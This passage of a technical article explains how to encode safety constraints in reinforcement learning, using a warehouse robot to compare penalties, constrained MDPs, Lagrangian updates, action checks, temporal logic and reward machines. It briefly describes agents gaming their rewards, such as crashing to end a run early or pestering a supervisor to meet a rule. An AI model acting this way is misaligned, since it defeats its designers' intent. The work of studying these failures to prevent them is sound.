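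More than half of the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that expressed the wrong task, meaning that its best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. Most submissions (83%) worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best state and being both was the worst, and gave them 1.0 and −1.0. The same participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under those values, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 per step. Walking to the food can take nine steps, in which case the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives.

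Booth and colleagues traced such mistakes to a habit of scoring each state by how good it seems, without considering the total over a run. They found this reasoning in 83% of participants, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The same habit would mislead the warehouse designer, who might give a collision the lowest score because it is the worst thing that can happen. Setting w = 1,000 does this, but the robot still takes the shortcut.

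Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward function works well with one algorithm or group of settings but badly with others. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected an earlier one that did far better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant's rejected reward function scored 138,092 over all of training, while the submitted one scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. In separate computer experiments on 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 changed their ranking almost completely, with a correlation of 0.07 between the two rankings (1 would mean the same order).

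These results come from one toy task with no safety constraint, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often professional teams make these errors. But the participants had to choose only four numbers, and they had a score they could have copied. A designer who tunes a collision weight by watching the robot has a harder job, because collisions are rare.

### Calculating a penalty that is large enough

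*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in systems where the same action in the same state always has the same result, any penalty of at least a certain finite size makes the best policy avoid failure wherever avoidance is possible. The resulting policy also earns as much task reward as any safe policy can. The smallest sufficient penalty depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the time between a fatal mistake and the failure itself, and designers often cannot compute it. Massiani and colleagues expect this smallest penalty to work best in practice, because very large ones can impair exploration and cause numerical problems.

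Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give an explicit formula for a similar setting. A car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent it. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between entering such a hopeless state and the violation, and suppose that after a violation the agent loses C on every step for ever. If task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy is safe whenever

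C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10 and about 6.5 when H is 200. These values are small because the agent incurs C at every step forever after a violation, and because a violation is certain once it enters a hopeless state. The designer must list the violations but doesn't need to know which states are hopeless. Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm that estimates r_min and r_max from experience, sets C accordingly and looks ahead with a learned simulator. On several simulated movement tasks, it matched the performance of other safe-learning methods with far fewer violations.

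Neither result covers the warehouse, where the shortcut usually does no harm. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow for chance. They define a Minmax penalty, which in terms of a weight to subtract is the larger of −R_min and

(R_max − R_min) × D / C

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards for a single step. D, the diameter, is the longest average time any policy takes to finish a run. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect safety (it is unrelated to the C in the previous formula). Each pair of policies has a state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences across all pairs. Taken literally, this definition would make C zero if two routes were equally safe, so it is useful only for policies that differ in safety.

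The formula is a cautious version of the break-even calculation. Its numerator is the largest gain from violating that the rewards could allow, rather than the actual gain, and its denominator is the smallest difference in risk. In the paper's simplest example, every step has a reward of −1, the goal is two steps away and an unsafe state is one step away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only 1, the best policy goes straight there because that ends the run sooner. Any penalty above 2 makes the agent go to the goal instead, and 2 is also the value the formula gives.

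The Minmax penalty can be far less exact in other cases. Suppose rewards in the warehouse range from −0.1 to 10 per step, the longest trips average 120 steps and the two routes differ in risk by 0.001. The penalty is then about 1.2 million, roughly 300 times the break-even penalty, because the formula covers the possibility that every step of the dangerous route has a reward of 10.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty above this value, the best policy reaches unsafe states as rarely as possible, whatever the task rewards are within their range. That may still be often in an environment where chance matters a lot. Their theorem also includes the converse, that every smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which looks too strong. In the warehouse, a penalty of 5,000 is enough for the parcels in question, and in one version of their own example, a penalty below the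 threshold also produced safe policies.

The proof assumes no discounting and that a run ends when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. It also assumes that a policy that never finishes has an infinitely bad return, which rules out the parked robot. The proof treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase and hitting a baby (the paper's example) receive the same penalty.

Computing D and C exactly would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the algorithm that Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested instead tracks the lowest and highest values that the agent has estimated for any state and uses the gap between them as the penalty. This leaves C out. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training as the estimates spread apart.

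In a grid with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced at random, small fixed penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. More randomness led to a larger learned penalty, though failures also rose. In a harder simulation, a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, and any collision ended the run. The robot failed far less often with the learned penalty than with the same algorithm without it, or with two methods that limit a separate cost. Those two methods earned higher returns by taking risky routes. The tests support using the algorithm in practice, but they do not test the theorem, because the algorithm's penalty differs from the theorem's. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) again set the penalty to the same gap between values,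 and stress that this adds no new settings for a designer to tune.

### When a large penalty is enough

A large penalty suits a rule never to enter certain states if there is a safe way to do the task, the task reward is bounded, and the violating action raises the probability of harm by more than some minimum. If the reward for delivering an urgent parcel had no upper limit, it could outweigh any fixed penalty for a collision. If passing a person carried a one in a billion chance of contact, the penalty would have to be in the billions to make a robot give up even a small gain.

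The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the robot gains a reward of 4 for each unit by which it exceeds a speed limit. A penalty of w per unit removes all speeding once w is above 4. If the penalty is instead w times the square of the excess, some speeding always remains, because the robot earns the most reward by exceeding the limit by 2/w, which shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero. *CSPO* notes that, in general, smooth penalties such as squares typically match the original constraint only as the weight goes to infinity.

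These guarantees apply to the best policy, but training may produce a different one. Many algorithms also give the agent a bonus for varying its choices, which helps it explore. With that bonus, according to *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), a large penalty can bring the best policy as close to safe as the designer likes, but it no longer guarantees complete safety. *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that a learned policy may still violate its constraints, especially in situations unlike those in training.

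Finally, the sensors have to detect the violation. If the bumper registers one collision in ten at random, the average penalty per collision falls to a tenth, and the designer can allow for this because the break-even weight simply rises to 40,000. But if the bumper never registers some kinds of collision, no weight can make up for that.

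## Stating the constraint as a separate limit

The break-even penalty suits a rule that forbids the shortcut altogether. An owner may instead accept a stated amount of harm, such as an average of one collision per 10,000 deliveries. The shortcut causes one collision per 1,000 deliveries, so the robot stays within this limit if it takes the shortcut on at most 10% of its deliveries. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on the full 10% and earns an average of 0.4 points more per delivery than always taking the long route.

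No penalty weight singles out that policy. If the robot takes the shortcut on a fraction p of its trips, its average advantage per trip is

p × (4 − 0.001 × w)

For any fixed w, this is a straight line in p, so its highest point is at one end unless the line is flat. With w below 4,000, the robot scores highest by always taking the shortcut, which causes ten times the permitted collisions. With w above 4,000, it scores highest by never taking the shortcut, which meets the budget but gives up the 0.4 points. At exactly 4,000, every value of p scores the same, so the score gives no reason to choose 10% over 100%.

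An owner who would rather be too careful can still set w above 4,000 and accept slower deliveries, but they are then choosing a different rule from the one they stated.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost signals (separate counts of harm), C₁ to C_K, each with its own budget, d₁ to d_K. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_Cₖ(π) its expected total cost on signal k, the problem is to

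maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

A policy that stays within every budget is called feasible. The task reward ranks only feasible policies, so no amount of reward can make up for exceeding a budget. In the warehouse, the cost signal is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.0001 per trip.

A separate limit avoids some of the problems with fixed penalties. If an engineer multiplies the delivery and time rewards by 10, the best policy still takes the shortcut on 10% of trips. If urgent parcels raise the gain from the shortcut to 12, the robot uses its allowed shortcuts on urgent parcels first, but the total number of collisions stays within the limit.

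### Szepesvári's two-state example

Csaba Szepesvári gives an even smaller example in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An agent starts in one of two states, left or right, and only its first step counts. Each action is scored on task reward and on a second measure, which must average at least 0. On the left, the agent can stay, which scores 0 on both, or move right, which scores 1 on task reward but −1 on the second measure. On the right, it can only stay, which scores 1 on both.

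Suppose 80% of runs start on the left. An agent that always moves averages 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on the second measure, which breaks the requirement. An agent that always stays meets the requirement but earns an average task reward of only 0.2. The best policy moves with probability 25%, which gives an average of exactly 0 on the second measure and a task reward of 0.4. If the two measures are instead added together with a weight λ on the second, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent then always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if it is above 1. At exactly 1, moving and staying are worth the same, so no value of λ makes the 25% policy the only best one.

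An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Here the optimal policy has to randomise, and the right probability depends on where runs begin. If only 60% of runs start on the left, the agent can move with probability 2/3. If the shortcut is available on only half of the warehouse robot's deliveries, the robot can take it on 20% of those and still meet the budget.

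Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to think that the right weights turn a CMDP into an ordinary MDP, and compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does. Knowing Bob's strategy therefore doesn't tell her how to play, although playing the same way is the only strategy Bob couldn't exploit by changing his own. Similarly, under the optimal weight, the best constrained policy is one of many that score equally well. Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints.

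Szepesvári points out that randomness also raises practical questions of accountability and explanation. A manager would struggle to tell an injured worker that the robot had entered the aisle by chance. With one budget, the best policy needs to randomise in at most one state. The warehouse robot could avoid randomness by taking the shortcut on every tenth trip, but its state would then have to include a trip counter.

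### Adjusting the penalty during training

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to let the algorithm adjust the penalty weight. For one cost signal, the method uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint. While λ stays fixed, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ times the cost subtracted from the reward. The algorithm improves the policy under the current λ, measures the policy's cost, and then updates the multiplier:

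new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d))

The multiplier λ rises when the cost exceeds the budget and falls when the cost is below the budget. The step size η sets how fast λ changes.

For the warehouse, let J_C be the number of collisions per 10,000 deliveries, so the budget d is 1, and let η be 300. Assume that in each round the robot learns the best policy for the current λ and the algorithm measures its collision rate exactly. In the first round λ is 0, so the robot always takes the shortcut and causes 10 collisions, 9 over the budget. λ rises by 300 × 9 = 2,700. This is still below the break-even penalty of 4,000, so the robot takes the shortcut again in the second round and λ rises to 5,400. In the third round the robot takes the long route and has no collisions. This is 1 under the budget, so λ falls by 300.

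| Round | λ during the round | Route | Collisions per 10,000 | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Shortcut | 10 | +2,700 |
| 2 | 2,700 | Shortcut | 10 | +2,700 |
| 3 | 5,400 | Long | 0 | −300 |
| 4 to 7 | 5,100 falling to 4,200 | Long | 0 | −300 each |
| 8 | 3,900 | Shortcut | 10 | +2,700 |
| 9 to 17 | 6,600 falling to 4,200 | Long | 0 | −300 each |
| 18 | 3,900 | Shortcut | 10 | +2,700 |

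From round 8 on, the robot uses the shortcut in one round out of ten, so it meets the budget exactly on average. But in any single round, the policy either exceeds the budget tenfold or uses none of it. A designer who stopped training after round 18 would deploy a robot that always takes the shortcut. In practice, the measured collision rate would also be noisy because collisions are rare.

Szepesvári suggests updating the policy slowly and the multiplier quickly, so that the probability of taking the shortcut can settle at an intermediate value. Most published two-speed methods do the opposite, as in the table, and the policy keeps swinging between extremes. In his simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, only the slowly changing quantity settled at its best value, and it did so slowly, with oscillations. He had not seen a complete proof that the approach works in general.

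### Why the right multiplier does not identify the right policy

Some papers give a more optimistic account of the Lagrangian method. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that it is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy with unlimited data, because CMDPs have a zero duality gap. This means that at the best multiplier, the highest value of L equals the highest return of any feasible policy. The warehouse has this property. At λ = 4,000, a robot that takes the shortcut on a fraction p of trips has a Lagrangian advantage per trip of

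p × (4 − 4,000 × 0.001) + 4,000 × 0.0001 = 0.4

That matches the 0.4 points that the best feasible policy gains. However, p has dropped out of the formula, so the Lagrangian gives the right return but doesn't determine which policy achieves it.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. An agent that flips a coin at every step to choose between its two options spends a third of its time in each of the three places, which is optimal.

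Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in region 1 and λ₂ for each step in region 2. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there, leaving too little time for the regions. If either weight is above 1, it moves to the region with the larger weight and stays there. With the correct multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits region 2. Unlike the warehouse owner, a designer here cannot resort to a heavier penalty, because no pair of weights forces the agent to meet both requirements.

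Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by making the multipliers part of the agent's state. During training, the agent learns how to act for many values of λ₁ and λ₂. After training, the system keeps updating the multipliers as the agent acts, so each one tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on its requirement. If the agent spends too little time in region 1, λ₁ rises until it passes 1, and the agent goes to that region. Once the agent has spent enough time there, λ₁ falls and the agent leaves.

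This procedure provably satisfies the requirements in the long run with probability one, and its average reward comes within a small margin of the optimum. The margin shrinks as the step size does. The proof assumes that some policy can more than meet every requirement, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent's measured rewards are unbiased estimates of the policy's true averages. In a test on a 10-by-10 map, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

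The guarantee covers the agent's behaviour over time while the updates continue, but not any single policy that a designer might extract and deploy without them. In the warehouse, if the multiplier responds to actual collisions, the deployed robot takes the shortcut until it has hit enough people to push λ above 4,000, then avoids the aisle until λ falls again. A cost signal of 0.001 for every shortcut trip would produce the same average without waiting for an injury, but the designer would need to know the risk in advance.

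*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) also puts the constraint into the state, as a running total of past violations. The penalty for a further violation depends on that total, but the reward formula never changes, which makes learning easier to analyse. The paper proves that the total excess cost and the total shortfall in reward both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 times as many steps, the average excess cost per step is therefore about a tenth as large. The result applies to problems small enough to list every state, and the algorithm must be given in advance the margin by which some policy can meet the constraint.

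### The case against fixed penalties

The difficulty also arises outside reinforcement learning. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default for any deep learning problem with a non-negotiable requirement. One reason they give is that the penalised problem may share no solution with the original. In their example, the task is to find the x between 0 and π/2 that minimises cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. For a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos(x) is about 0.87.

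The penalised version minimises cos(x) + c × sin(x) for a fixed coefficient c. This sum is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine is at its maximum. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, and x = π/6 is still worse than both.

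This failure is worse than the one in the warehouse, where the right policy at least ties for first place at the break-even penalty. A policy that chooses randomly between two routes gets a weighted average of their rewards and costs, so it falls on the straight line between them. A neural network with one fixed set of parameters may be unable to mix solutions this way. The plain Lagrangian update also fails on the cosine example, because it never settles. Ramirez and colleagues damped the update, so that the multiplier responds to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, and found the right answer at every limit they tested.

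Their second reason is that penalties take many runs to tune. To train a network in which at least half the parameters are zero, they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The Lagrangian method came that close with 15 of the same 20 values used as its step size. It reached 84% accuracy, against 74% for the penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient. The Lagrangian method added about 5% to the running time in this test and under 2% in the first.

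They also argue that limits make designers more accountable. Raising the limit from one collision per 10,000 deliveries to five visibly relaxes the safety rule. Lowering the penalty weight w from 5,000 to 3,000 looks like routine tuning, even though it increases the warehouse robot's collisions from zero to ten. Anyone can check whether a trained system meets a stated limit, but a penalty weight doesn't specify how many collisions are acceptable.

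Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences without a clear threshold, such as a mild dislike of jerky movement, and that a moderately tuned penalty is often adequate in practice. They also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that damping the oscillation adds more settings, and that a network may satisfy a limit on its training data but violate it on new data. They reply that penalised training has the same trouble with new data and shifts the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. Their experiments do not involve agents that act over time, so evidence from reinforcement learning must come from other work.

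### Specifying behaviour by how often it may happen

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on video game characters, in work done at the game company Ubisoft. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time.

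The first experiments used fixed penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With the marker requirement alone, all seven training runs met it and many also did well on the task. With the lava requirement added, only 2 of 49 weight combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and did well on the task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer or better-placed search might have succeeded, but each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven.

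In their constrained version, Roy and colleagues set each cost signal to 1 when the agent does something unwanted and 0 otherwise. The average cost is then the fraction of time the agent spends doing it, so a designer can write a limit such as "at most 1% of the time in lava". The training algorithm adjusts one multiplier per requirement. When they imposed five requirements one at a time, the trained agents met each one.

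When they imposed all five together, the agent met every requirement but stopped reaching the goal. It had settled into harmless behaviour, like the robot that stays parked, and could not get better at the task without temporarily breaking a limit. Roy and colleagues fixed this by also requiring the agent to reach its goal in 99% of runs. The multiplier for this requirement also increased the weight on the ordinary task reward whenever the agent was failing, which sped up learning. The final agents met all the requirements and completed the task. The same method worked with four behavioural requirements on a larger map with buildings and uneven ground, though training took up to 50 million steps.

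Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and removed the task reward. They trained a six-legged wheeled robot to stand up using only constraints, including limits on its final joint positions and bans on falling and on its body touching the floor. The multipliers acted as automatically tuned weights. The robot learned to stand in simulation and then stood in reality without further training, while policies trained on five hand-written rewards failed to reach the target pose. Those rewards were fairly simple, combining one term for the pose with a penalty for falling, and Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every reward would fail.

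These results show that limits can be much easier to specify than weights. They are weaker evidence about serious hazards, since it is acceptable for a game character to spend 1% of its time in lava.

### Blocking actions and ending runs

If even one violation is unacceptable, a designer can put a check between the policy and the motors. The check predicts what the policy's chosen action will do and, if the action would be unsafe, replaces it with a safe one. The warehouse robot might have a controller that brakes whenever a person is close ahead, whatever the policy chooses. The drone filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested works this way.

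Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared such a check with a Lagrangian method on three simulated balancing tasks: a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a small drone. The agent chose how to act and how long to wait before acting again, and longer waits were better. Before each action, the system predicted the next state and switched to a precomputed stabilising controller if the prediction crossed a threshold. A Lagrangian agent with the same threshold as its cost signal violated it up to 35% of the time, and its average waits were 21 to 52% shorter than those of the agent with the check.

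The check depends on accurate predictions and a safe backup action. The guarantee in *Learning When to Act* holds near a known balance point, where a simple model predicts the next state accurately. Braking works in the warehouse only if the robot can stop in time and standing still in the aisle is safe. The policy may also come to rely on the check, so Haroon and colleagues subtract 100 points each time the check intervenes.

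Another option is to end the run when the agent breaks a rule, so that it loses any reward it could still have earned. The robot will avoid the shortcut only if a collision would lose it at least 4,000 points of future reward. At 4 to 8 points per trip, that is several hundred trips, so the robot would start using the shortcut again near the end of its run, when it has less reward left to lose.

Ending the run can also backfire when the remaining reward is negative. *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that unless rewards stay positive, the agent tends to end its run on purpose. The warehouse robot loses 0.1 points every second, so if a pallet blocks both routes, it can improve its return by crashing into something.

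*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) reports a further problem, found when training a four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on contacts, forces and joint movements. When any violation ended the run, the robot never got far enough to learn and earned zero reward. The researchers instead gave each violation a probability of ending the run that grew with the violation's size. The maximum probability was 100% for serious violations, such as the robot's body hitting the ground, and rose from 5% to 25% during training for the rest. In simulation, the trained robot exceeded its torque limits 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a penalty-based method, and earned more reward. The real robot then climbed stairs and obstacles. The method makes violations much rarer but, unlike a reliable check on each action, does not rule them out.

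### What a separate limit leaves unsolved

A budget applies only to the harm that the cost signal counts. If the bumper registers one collision in ten, a robot that always takes the shortcut appears to have 1 collision per 10,000 deliveries, which is exactly the budget. The multiplier stops rising and the robot keeps using the shortcut. As with a penalty weight, the designer can correct for a known detection rate but not for types of collision that the bumper never registers. A cost signal learned from human judgements can have similar gaps.

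Budgets on average cost also don't limit how much harm occurs in a single shift. In the first section, a policy that dents two cartons every shift and one that dents 200 in one shift out of 100 both met the same budget. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds the damage so far to the robot's state and penalises only the runs that go over the limit, by λ times their total damage. The first policy then loses nothing. With λ = 4,000, the second loses 800,000 points in its one bad shift, or 8,000 per shift on average, so it is no longer worth choosing.

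The same penalty can also bound the probability of exceeding the limit c. Let G be the difference between the best return with no limit and the best return of a policy that never exceeds c. The optimal policy under the penalty must score at least as well as the best policy that never exceeds c, so its average penalty is at most G. Every run that exceeds c has a penalty of at least λ × c, so the probability of such a run is at most G / (λ × c). If G is 400 points per shift and c is two cartons, a λ of 4,000 keeps the probability at or below 5%. G is usually unknown, so Jiang and colleagues start with a high λ and reduce it gradually while recent runs stay within the limit.

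Even when the final policy stays within its limit, the agent may exceed it many times during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the standard update, which reacts late because it responds to accumulated violations. An existing alternative, PID, also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues' own method, ADRC, tightens the limit gradually and estimates disturbances as they occur. They measured how much of training each method spent over the limit on two simulated driving tasks, using two common learning algorithms, PPO and TRPO.

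| Multiplier update | CarPush, PPO | CarPush, TRPO | RacecarGoal, PPO | RacecarGoal, TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68% | 55% | 81% | 64% |
| PID | 62% | 45% | 72% | 49% |
| ADRC | 42% | 29% | 47% | 34% |

The best method still spent 29 to 47% of training over the limit. On a separate swimming task, fully trained policies broke the limit 12 to 14% of the time with ADRC and 28 to 38% with PID. A warehouse robot trained this way should learn in a simulator or have a separate check on its actions.

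Finally, the limits may be impossible to meet together. The shortcut saves 40 seconds, so a robot that uses it on 10% of trips saves an average of 4 seconds per trip. If the owner also demands an average saving of 8 seconds, the robot has to use the shortcut on 20% of trips and will have two collisions per 10,000 deliveries instead of one. No policy meets both limits, so at least one of the multipliers will keep growing.

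Roy and colleagues trained an agent under a requirement it could not meet, which was never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without limit, and the agent's performance collapsed and had not recovered by the end of training, even after they replaced the requirement with an achievable one. Capping the multipliers' share of the total weight prevented the collapse, but the agent still could not meet the original requirement. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating a multiplier that never stops growing as a sign that the constraint may be impossible. This isn't proof, because the multiplier also keeps growing when an agent has not yet learned to comply. In small problems with known probabilities, a designer can usually check in advance whether any policy meets all the limits, provided that policies may randomise and every limit uses the same discount factor. Szepesvári shows that the check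 is NP-hard if policies may not randomise, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

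## Rules that depend on conditions or on what happened earlier

Suppose the warehouse owner lets the robot use the shortcut only while it has a supervisor's permission. The supervisor withdraws permission when people start work in the aisle and restores it when they leave. This rule is history-dependent because the supervisor's latest message, which may have arrived an hour ago, determines whether the robot may enter.

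A reward function that depends only on the robot's position and action cannot express this rule, because driving into the aisle earns the same reward with or without permission. If the designer subtracts 3 for entering, the shortcut still gains 1 and the robot always takes it. If the designer subtracts 5, the shortcut loses 1 and the robot never takes it, even with permission.

The fix is to add to the state whether the robot has permission to enter the aisle. The reward function can then subtract 20 for entering without permission and nothing for entering with it, so the shortcut is worth 4 on a permitted trip and −16 on a forbidden one. The policy also needs access to this information. If the robot cannot see whether it has permission, and has it on 60% of trips, entering incurs an average penalty of 0.4 × 20 = 8. This exceeds the shortcut's value of 4, so the robot avoids the aisle even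 when it has permission. With a penalty of 5, the average is only 2, so the robot enters on every trip, including the forbidden ones.

A single yes-or-no entry is enough here because only the latest message matters. If each permission covers at most three trips, the state also needs a counter. Recording the full history would cover any rule, but the number of possible histories quickly becomes unmanageable. With one yes-or-no event per step, there are more than a million after 20 steps.

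### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible runs. For each kind, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

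One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction. In a warehouse version, a robot goes through two aisles in a row and must keep to the same side in both, either left or right. Let L₂ and R₂ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the second aisle. Left-left has to score higher than left-right, so L₂ must be greater than R₂. Right-right has to score higher than right-left, so R₂ must be greater than L₂. These cannot both be true. The contradiction disappears if the state records which side the robot used in the first aisle, because the reward in the second aisle can then depend on whether the sides match.

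A designer can check in advance whether a task has this problem if the environment is finite and its probabilities are known. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable Markov reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments and found some inexpressible tasks under nearly every setting. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them, so a reward designed for one warehouse may not suit another with a different layout.

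Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They start from a person's preferences between histories, including gambles between histories, and state five axioms. The first four are standard in the theory of rational choice:

- **Completeness.** The person can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
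- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** A preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee that a reward exists, but the reward may depend on the entire history, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same event before two different histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor from 0 to 1. This factor is fixed for each event but can differ between events. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward represents the person's preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

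The permission rule violates the fifth axiom if the histories record only messages and movements. The owner prefers the shortcut to the long route after the message "permission granted", but prefers the long route after "permission withdrawn". Under the axiom, an earlier message can only multiply the difference in value between the two routes by a factor from 0 to 1, which cannot reverse the preference. If every observation includes the current permission, entering with permission and entering without it become different events with different rewards, and the rule no longer violates the axiom.

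Cost budgets violate independence for a reason unrelated to memory. Under the earlier budget of one collision per 10,000 deliveries, the owner prefers the long route to always taking the shortcut, which causes ten. If each option is replaced by a 90% chance of the long route and a 10% chance of that option, the mixture with the shortcut causes one collision per 10,000 deliveries. That is within the budget and faster than always taking the long route, so the owner's preference reverses.

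### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The designer needs an exact statement of the rule before deciding what the state must record. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for rules about sequences of events. Engineers first used it to specify how computer systems should behave. It combines yes-or-no facts with operators about time. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes what these operators mean, roughly as follows.

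| Formula | Meaning | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | a is true at the next step | X stopped |
| G a | a is always true | G not-in-stairwell |
| F a | a is eventually true | F delivered |
| a U b | a stays true until b becomes true, which must happen | waiting U loaded |

The permission rule is G(in-aisle → permission), where the arrow means "if … then". A rule of the form "if this happens, do that later" combines G and F. For example, G(contact → F report) means that whenever the robot makes contact with a person, it must report the contact at some later time.

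Small choices in a formula can matter. A designer might write "after permission is withdrawn, stay out until it is reissued" as

G(withdrawn → (not-in-aisle U reissued))

But U requires the second event to happen eventually. If the supervisor never reissues permission, the robot violates this formula even if it stays out of the aisle for ever. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula would have a reason to get permission reissued, perhaps by pestering the supervisor. The designer can fix this by adding an alternative to the formula that the robot satisfies by staying out for ever.

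In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alur, Bansal and colleagues point out that logical rules make testing easier because engineers can independently check whether a trained policy satisfies them. A reward function doesn't allow this check, because a high score does not show which rules the policy followed.

### Reward machines

Most learning algorithms need rewards, so the designer still has to turn the formula into numbers. One tool for this is the reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes as a type of finite state machine. It has a fixed set of internal states (two are enough for the permission rule) and moves between them when certain events occur. Its current state determines which reward function applies.

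| Machine state | Extra reward for entering the aisle | Event that changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 0 | Supervisor withdraws permission |
| Withdrawn | −20 | Supervisor reissues permission |

The same movement can therefore earn different rewards at different times. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot delivering mail to an office. The machine gives no reward in its first state and moves to its second when the robot collects the mail. An agent that knows the task has two stages may also learn it faster.

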